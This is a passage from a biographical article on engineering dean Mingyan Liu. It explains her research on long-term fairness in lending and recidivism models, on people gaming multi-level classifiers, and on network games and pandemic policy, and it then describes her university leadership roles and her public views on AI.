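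If α is the qualification rate, s the share of qualified people who stay qualified and g the share of unqualified people who become qualified, the next rate is αs + (1 − α)g. With s = 0.9 and g = 0.2, the rate eventually settles at 0.2 ÷ 0.3, or about 67 per cent. If g were 0.3 instead, it would settle at 75 per cent.

The lender's decisions affect both s and g. Acceptance may give people resources or encouragement that help them become or stay qualified, which the paper calls the "leg-up" effect. It may also weaken their motivation, because they already have what they wanted. Whether a fairness constraint helps depends on which effect is stronger.

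Suppose credit scores are equally informative in two groups, but people in one group find it harder to become or stay qualified. That group will have a lower qualification rate, so a given score is weaker evidence that one of its members will repay, and a lender under no fairness constraint will require a higher score from them. A constraint that equalises either approval rates or true positive rates makes the lender lower the cut-off for this group and raise it for the other. If being approved helps people stay qualified, this change narrows the gap in qualification rates without closing it, but if approval weakens their motivation, the gap widens.

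For example, a constraint might lead the lender to accept 100 more people from the disadvantaged group and 100 fewer from the other. If acceptance raises a person's chance of being qualified next time by ten percentage points, the disadvantaged group gains ten qualified members and the other loses ten. If acceptance lowers that chance by ten points, these effects reverse.

This result depends on scores having the same distribution among equally qualified people in both groups. If the distributions differ, a constraint can create a gap between groups that would otherwise have ended up equal.

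The two papers also define "equal opportunity" differently. The 2019 paper uses equal false positive rates, so people who would not repay have the same chance of a loan in both groups, while the 2020 paper uses equal true positive rates, which gives the same chance to people who would repay. A lender who approves 80 per cent of those who would repay in both groups, but 10 per cent of those who would not in one group and 20 per cent in the other, meets the 2020 definition but not the 2019 one. According to a footnote in the 2019 paper, other versions are possible and the analysis is essentially the same, but any comparison of the two papers' results for "equal opportunity" needs to account for which rate each uses.

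Zhang and her co-authors applied the 2020 model to FICO credit scores of white and African American borrowers. They took starting repayment rates and score distributions from the data. Because the data covered only one point in time, they simulated how people would respond to decisions, assuming that acceptance helps. When both groups responded in the same way, African American borrowers remained the disadvantaged group, and equal approval rates generally brought the groups closer than equal true positive rates did. Helping unqualified borrowers after they received loans always raised repayment rates, but it did not always make the groups more equal.

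The second experiment used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. The "qualification rate" in this case is the reoffending rate, and a positive decision means prison. The team again simulated the changes over time, without a fairness constraint. When they assumed that prison reduces reoffending, a lower cut-off for imprisonment led to less reoffending in every case that settled. When they assumed that prison increases it, a higher cut-off did so in 99 per cent of cases. These results mostly follow from the assumptions and can't show which assumption is true of real prisons. Less predictably, 29 per cent of the simulations never settled when prison reduced reoffending and the classifier used its optimal cut-off. The model has an equilibrium, but the reoffending rate can keep swinging around it.

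A lender or court may not know how people respond to its decisions. Liu returned to this problem in *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, a 2023 NeurIPS conference paper, according to the bibliography *Mingyan Liu*.

### Honest effort and gaming

People may also deliberately change their behaviour or data to get a better decision from a classifier. Strategic classification is the study of classifiers whose subjects do this. For example, a job applicant can learn a skill or falsely claim it on a CV, and an employer who sees only the CV cannot tell the difference. If lying is easier, a purely self-interested applicant will always lie.

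Liu worked on this problem with Kun Jin, who led a 2022 paper on incentive mechanisms for strategic classification. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) summarises that paper as concluding that, in a single test, people will improve honestly only if some form of improvement is more cost-effective than every form of gaming. For other cases, Jin and his co-authors proposed outside help such as subsidies. Ziyuan Huang and Lina Alkarmi, who also led the study of data-breach costs, looked for a solution that relies only on the design of the tests. They presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026.

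Their model is a ladder of levels with rising rewards. At each step a person takes a test, and a high score brings promotion, a low score brings relegation, and a score in between leaves the person where they are. Honest improvement and gaming raise the score equally, but only improvement raises the person's real skill. Skill fades over time, while higher levels add to it, for example through better teaching. Huang and colleagues proved that nobody will choose honest effort, however well the tests are designed, if

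(1 − βγ)c⁺ > c⁻

The symbols are:

- c⁺, the cost of one unit of honest improvement;
- c⁻, the cost of raising the score by one unit through gaming;
- β, the discount factor, which is the value today of one unit of reward at the next step (not the number of arrivals, as in the retention model);
- γ, the share of skill that remains at the next step.

A unit of improvement takes c⁺ of effort now, but a fraction γ of it remains at the next step and saves γc⁺ of effort then. That saving is worth βγc⁺ today, so the net effort is (1 − βγ)c⁺. If c⁺ = 1, c⁻ = 0.5, β = 0.9 and γ = 0.8, gaming a single test takes half as much effort as honest improvement, so people game. In repeated tests, the net effort of improvement is (1 − 0.72) × 1 = 0.28, which is less than 0.5, so the barrier disappears.

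### Choosing the thresholds

Removing the barrier makes honest effort possible, but the thresholds determine whether people choose it. Suppose each level above the first adds another 0.1 to skill at every step. A person at level 2 with a skill of 0.5 then loses 0.1 and gains 0.1, so their skill stays at 0.5. At level 3, the steady value is 1.0. Huang and colleagues set each level's threshold at its steady value.

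A person at level 2 with a skill of 0.5 can reach level 3 by improving by 0.5, which reduces their payoff by 0.5, and can then stay there without further effort. Gaming reduces their payoff by only 0.25 at first, but their skill is still too low, so they have to keep gaming to avoid relegation. The shortfall shrinks by a fifth each time, and the total discounted reduction is 0.25 ÷ (1 − 0.72), or about 0.89. Honest improvement therefore reduces their payoff less, and it is worthwhile as long as promotion adds at least 0.05 to the reward at each step, which is worth 0.5 in total.

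If the threshold for level 2 were only 0.3, a person with a skill of 0.25 could gain the missing 0.05 by gaming once. The level's boost would then raise their real skill to 0.3, so they would never need to make an effort. If the threshold were 2.0, a person who reached it would have to make up 0.3 of lost skill at every step, and a small reward wouldn't justify that effort. For some thresholds in between, people improve if they are close, game if they are further away and give up if they are too far away.

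Huang and colleagues proved that people can reach any level honestly if the thresholds are well spaced, the reward is sufficient and gaming isn't too easy. For the values above, their proof requires c⁻ to be at least 0.38, which is stricter than the 0.28 at the barrier. It also requires the boost to keep growing with each level. Without a boost, the effort of maintaining skill eventually outweighs the reward, which limits the level people can reach honestly.

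The middle result, in which a person's level doesn't change, occurs when the classifier is unsure and abstains. Abstaining can reduce errors, but it leaves more people without a decision. Liu also co-authored papers on abstention in fair classification and in single strategic tests. In a companion paper, *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026), the results are random. If the classifier gives a person a 90 per cent chance of being qualified, it abstains with probability 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36, promotes with probability 0.576 and relegates with probability 0.064. At 50 per cent it always abstains. The paper compares people who never game with people who never improve, both acting myopically, and finds threshold sequences under which those who never game do better in the long run.

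The ICML paper also simulates a credit system in which customers work their way up to larger loans. Huang and colleagues took only the customers' starting positions from FICO scores. They chose the costs, the rate at which skill fades and the size of the boost themselves, then calculated the best response. The table shows how much utility the designer loses by misjudging one of these chosen values. The designer's utility combines accurate decisions, customers' real skill and the cost of rewards.

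| Value misjudged | Estimate 10% too low | Estimate 10% too high |
|---|---|---|
| Skill retained, γ | 0.4% | 82.4% |
| Discount factor, β | 0.0% | 32.8% |
| Cost of improvement, c⁺ | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Cost of gaming, c⁻ | 0.0% | 2.6% |
| Boost from each level | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A designer who overestimates how much skill people retain sets thresholds too high, and in the simulation everyone ended up gaming the system. It is therefore safer to assume that people forget quickly and care little about the future.

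The paper assumes that people know the thresholds, plan far ahead and choose the best response, and that skill grows and fades at certain rates, but it doesn't test these assumptions on real people. The model also gives everyone the same costs and discount factor. In the example above, a person with β = 0.5 would face an effective cost of 0.6, more than the 0.5 cost of gaming, and would never choose honest effort. The same ladder could therefore encourage one person to improve and another to cheat. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the ladder could disadvantage groups for whom effort costs more, although their design eventually brings people with different starting skills to the same level.

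## Department chair, associate dean and dean

Liu became chair of Electrical and Computer Engineering (ECE), one of two divisions of Michigan's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, in 2018. She also began publishing on adversarial examples that year. She ran ECE for almost five years, was an associate dean for the next three, and became dean of the engineering college in May 2026. Most public information about these posts comes from university announcements, which list achievements and rarely mention difficulties.

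### Running the department

Liu became Michigan's 15th chair of ECE on 1 September 2018, according to the University of Maryland's *Alumna Mingyan Liu named ECE chair at University of Michigan* (2018). The job covers faculty hiring and advancement, academic planning and the growth of degree programmes. Alec Gallimore, then dean of engineering, said he looked forward to her "innovative and inclusive leadership". She had just co-chaired a university task force on innovation, and from 2018 to 2020 she sat on the executive board of Rackham, Michigan's graduate school.

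In the 2019 profile *Mingyan Liu*, University of Michigan Innovation Partnerships set out her goals as chair. She wanted to work more with other parts of the university, recruit more nontraditional students, and fill gaps in the curriculum such as policy and security. She also wanted more students to help turn research into products.

By 2023, Liu had hired 14 faculty and managed an internal and an external review of the department, which led to a new strategic plan, according to Michigan Engineering's *Mingyan Liu named associate dean for academic affairs*. The announcement doesn't describe the plan or the reviewers' findings, and it gives no figures for nontraditional students or for students working on commercial projects.

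Some of the hiring came late in her term. The department welcomed four new faculty in its annual review (University of Michigan, 2022). In the next year's review, her interim successor, Dennis Sylvester, credited her with hiring seven more, who were starting in 2023–24 (University of Michigan, 2023). Their fields included computer networks, sustainable energy, machine learning and biomedical AI. If the total of 14 includes these seven, half of her hires started around the time she left or afterwards.

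The department also launched a master of engineering programme, which Sylvester said was for students who already know they want to work in industry. They can specialise in machine learning and data science, autonomous systems, or microelectronics and semiconductors. The department added the microelectronics option by 2022, the year the US government passed a law budgeting $52.7 billion over five years, mostly to bring chip manufacturing back to the country. In a letter in that year's review, Liu announced new machine-learning courses for undergraduates and graduates, and quantum computing courses for undergraduates.

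The COVID-19 pandemic began in the second year of her term. In 2020 and 2021 she served on the engineering college's COVID Council, which oversaw many of the policy decisions that kept teaching and research going. In a July 2026 interview with Michigan Engineering, she said that close to four of her five years as chair fell during or after the pandemic. She said this taught her to lead through a crisis and recover from one, and showed her the importance of "communication, transparency, and common sense".

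Liu continued her research while she was chair. In 2021 she and her colleague Lei Ying were core members of AI-EDGE, a new $20 million institute funded by the National Science Foundation (University of Michigan, 2021). The institute studies how to run and train AI across "edge" networks, meaning the phones, sensors, access points and other equipment at the outer ends of a communications network.

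### Games among groups

A few months before she became chair, Liu won a defence grant as principal investigator of "Multiscale Network Games of Collusion and Competition". The money came from the Army Research Office under the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative, a Department of Defense programme that funds basic research for up to five years. The University of Maryland's *Alum Mingyan Liu is PI for Multiscale Network Games* reports that the Department of Defense received 436 short proposals that year, narrowed them to 100 and funded 24. Maryland and Washington University in St. Louis both put the grant at $6.25 million. The 2019 profile gives $6.5 million, but the lower figure is better supported.

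The project was about how networks of people and organisations make decisions, with examples from diplomacy, street crime, cyber-terrorism, financial markets and supply chains. Michigan led the work, originally with the University of Southern California, Vanderbilt and the University of California, Los Angeles. By 2020 the Army's list of universities included Harvard and Washington University but not Vanderbilt.

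"Multiscale" refers to groups within groups. An employee's bonus, for example, may depend on how they compare with their colleagues and on how their company does against its rivals. *Multi-Scale Games* (Jin, Vorobeychik and Liu, 2021) uses this structure to find equilibria in games that are too large for the usual method. Yevgeniy Vorobeychik was the project's member at Washington University. The Army Research Office helped fund the paper.

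In the usual method, a computer takes one player at a time, works out that player's best response to everyone else, and repeats this until the game reaches an equilibrium. With 10,000 players in 100 groups of 100, each player might have to respond to 9,999 others. In Jin, Vorobeychik and Liu's model, players respond to individuals in their own group but only to the combined action of every other group, so each player has 99 individuals and 99 group totals to consider.

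Their faster algorithms also treat each group as a player. The computer chooses an action for the group, penalizes any difference between that action and the members' combined choices, and adjusts both until they agree. In one test with 10,000 players, this cut computing time from about 25 minutes to 12 seconds. A version for three or more levels solved games with a million players in under 15 minutes.

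These algorithms are guaranteed to reach an equilibrium only if, roughly, players don't react too strongly to one another. All the test games met the conditions, but Jin and colleagues generated the games at random. They named field data on how groups interact as an important next step.

### Modelling pandemic policy

In April 2020 the team turned to COVID-19, which involved decisions by individuals, local governments, states and nations. The U.S. Army's *Army project explores ways to encourage protective COVID-19 behaviors* (2020) quotes Liu as saying that the team wanted to find policies that would enable "more collaboration among communities rather than competition". She pointed out that states were fighting each other for federal medical supplies even as some planned their reopening together. A state that stayed open could also benefit from its neighbours' lockdowns, but its factories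 might help prevent shortages elsewhere.

Jia, Mate and colleagues (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Hierarchical Epidemic Control*, built a model of this kind of conflict. Vorobeychik and other members of the project were among the authors, but Liu was not. In the model, the federal government first recommends how much normal activity to allow. The states then make their own recommendations, and the counties set the actual rules. Each county tries to minimise

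w₁ × I + w₂ × (1 − a) + w₃ × (a − r)²

where a is the activity the county allows, from 0 for a complete lockdown to 1 for no restrictions; r is the level its state recommends; and I is the share of the county's people who become infected. The three weights add up to 1. They show how much the county cares about infections, the harm done by restrictions, and the cost of defying the state, such as fines or legal fees.

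Suppose that infections rise in proportion to activity, with I = 0.5a, and that the state recommends an activity level of 0.4. A county that puts a weight of 0.2 on infections, 0.4 on restrictions and 0.4 on defying the state does best by allowing 0.775, nearly twice the recommended level. If the weights are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the county still cares twice as much about restrictions as about infections, but it allows only about 0.51 because defiance carries a larger penalty.

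The county counts only its own infections, although its residents can infect people elsewhere. Jia and colleagues found that leaving decisions to lower levels of government generally raised the total cost to the population, but did better than one uniform policy in a small range of cases. Penalties did not always stop counties from relying on their neighbours' restrictions. The outcome depended on factors such as initial infection rates and how much contact there was between areas. The team used both artificial data and transport and census data from New York and New Jersey, but they calculated the governments' choices from the model. Their results therefore can't show whether decentralised policy made the real pandemic worse.

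### Associate dean for academic affairs

Liu left her post as department chair to become the college's associate dean for academic affairs on 1 June 2023. She oversaw budget planning, space allocation and faculty matters across all engineering departments, including hiring, promotion, tenure and merit reviews. She succeeded Steven Ceccio, who was by then leading the college and predicted that she would be "an excellent champion for our current and future faculty". Liu said she looked forward to helping faculty reach their goals through "collaborative problem-solving".

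The University of Michigan's *Mingyan Liu appointed next U-M Engineering dean* says that her leadership work has included developing policy, reviewing faculty equity, supporting teaching faculty and coaching people in mid-career. It doesn't report what the equity reviews found or what changed because of them. In January 2026, while still associate dean, she became the T. C. Chang Professor of Engineering, a title she holds through 2030, according to The University Record's *Regents Roundup* (2026).

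### Dean of engineering

The university announced Liu's appointment as the college's seventeenth dean in late April 2026. She took office on 15 May, and her term runs until 31 July 2029.

She replaced Karen Thole, who had been dean only since August 2024. Thole resigned to become the first director of a new National Security Institute at Penn State, where she had headed the mechanical engineering department from 2006 to 2021. Her appointment took effect on the day Liu became dean. According to Penn State, the institute will expand and coordinate security research outside the university's existing defence laboratory.

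Laurie McCauley, Michigan's provost, said Liu had "earned the trust and respect of colleagues across her field and across the university". Liu, who had then been at Michigan for more than 25 years, said, "In some sense, I feel like I grew up here." She said a leading engineering college should help decide what public higher education means over the next five to ten years.

She has promised to stay in touch with people across the college. In the July interview, she said that a good team needs "a healthy dose of criticism and friction". Her official Michigan Engineering profile describes regular meetings with faculty, staff, students, postdoctoral researchers and an outside advisory board, but lists no specific decisions she has made as dean.

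### Public statements on AI

When the university announced her appointment, Liu named the adoption of AI and threats to federal funding among the challenges facing higher education. In the July interview, she compared AI to "any other powerful tool" that people use for both good and bad. Her examples of good uses were speeding up scientific research, medical treatment and drug discovery, and taking over routine human work in hazardous places. The bad uses she named were amplifying misinformation and bias, and replacing activities that may be good for people's "cognitive, psychological, and physical health".

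Her most specific concern was that pressure on students to get a job quickly had contributed to grade inflation and "over-reliance on AI". This pressure conflicts with the college's aim of giving students an education that benefits them for life. Liu accepted that most students see a degree as a necessary step towards a career, and said the college was doing everything it could to help them. But she hoped they would also see their degree as "much more than a means to an end".

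She also said that the newer problems in higher education included the availability of AI tools and the "lack of consensus" on how to use them. She said she wanted the college to use AI responsibly in research and to teach students to do the same.

Liu expects AI to bring more disruption, but said that the college's mission of excellence in research and education would not change. She wants engineering education to keep hands-on learning and to continue teaching critical thinking, creativity and leadership. She also wants students to learn to care for one another and to work under pressure or in unclear situations. She called these skills "more important than ever".

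When asked about her own research in the same interview, she talked about scarce resources, incentives and cyber insurance, but didn't mention her papers on fairness or gaming in machine learning. A search under her name turned up no talks, panels or interviews on AI safety, alignment or regulation.

### Teaching, service and mentoring

Liu won the university's Elizabeth C. Crosby Research Award in 2003 and 2014, and her department gave her its Outstanding Achievement Award in 2010. The College of Engineering gave her its Excellence in Education Award in 2015 and its Excellence in Service Award in 2017. Maryland's electrical and computer engineering department named her a Distinguished Alumna in 2017. In 2026 she received Rackham's Distinguished Graduate Mentor Award.

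Liu is an IEEE Fellow and has served on the editorial boards of IEEE and Association for Computing Machinery journals. The IEEE Communications Society chose her as a Distinguished Lecturer for 2026–27, her first full academic year as dean.
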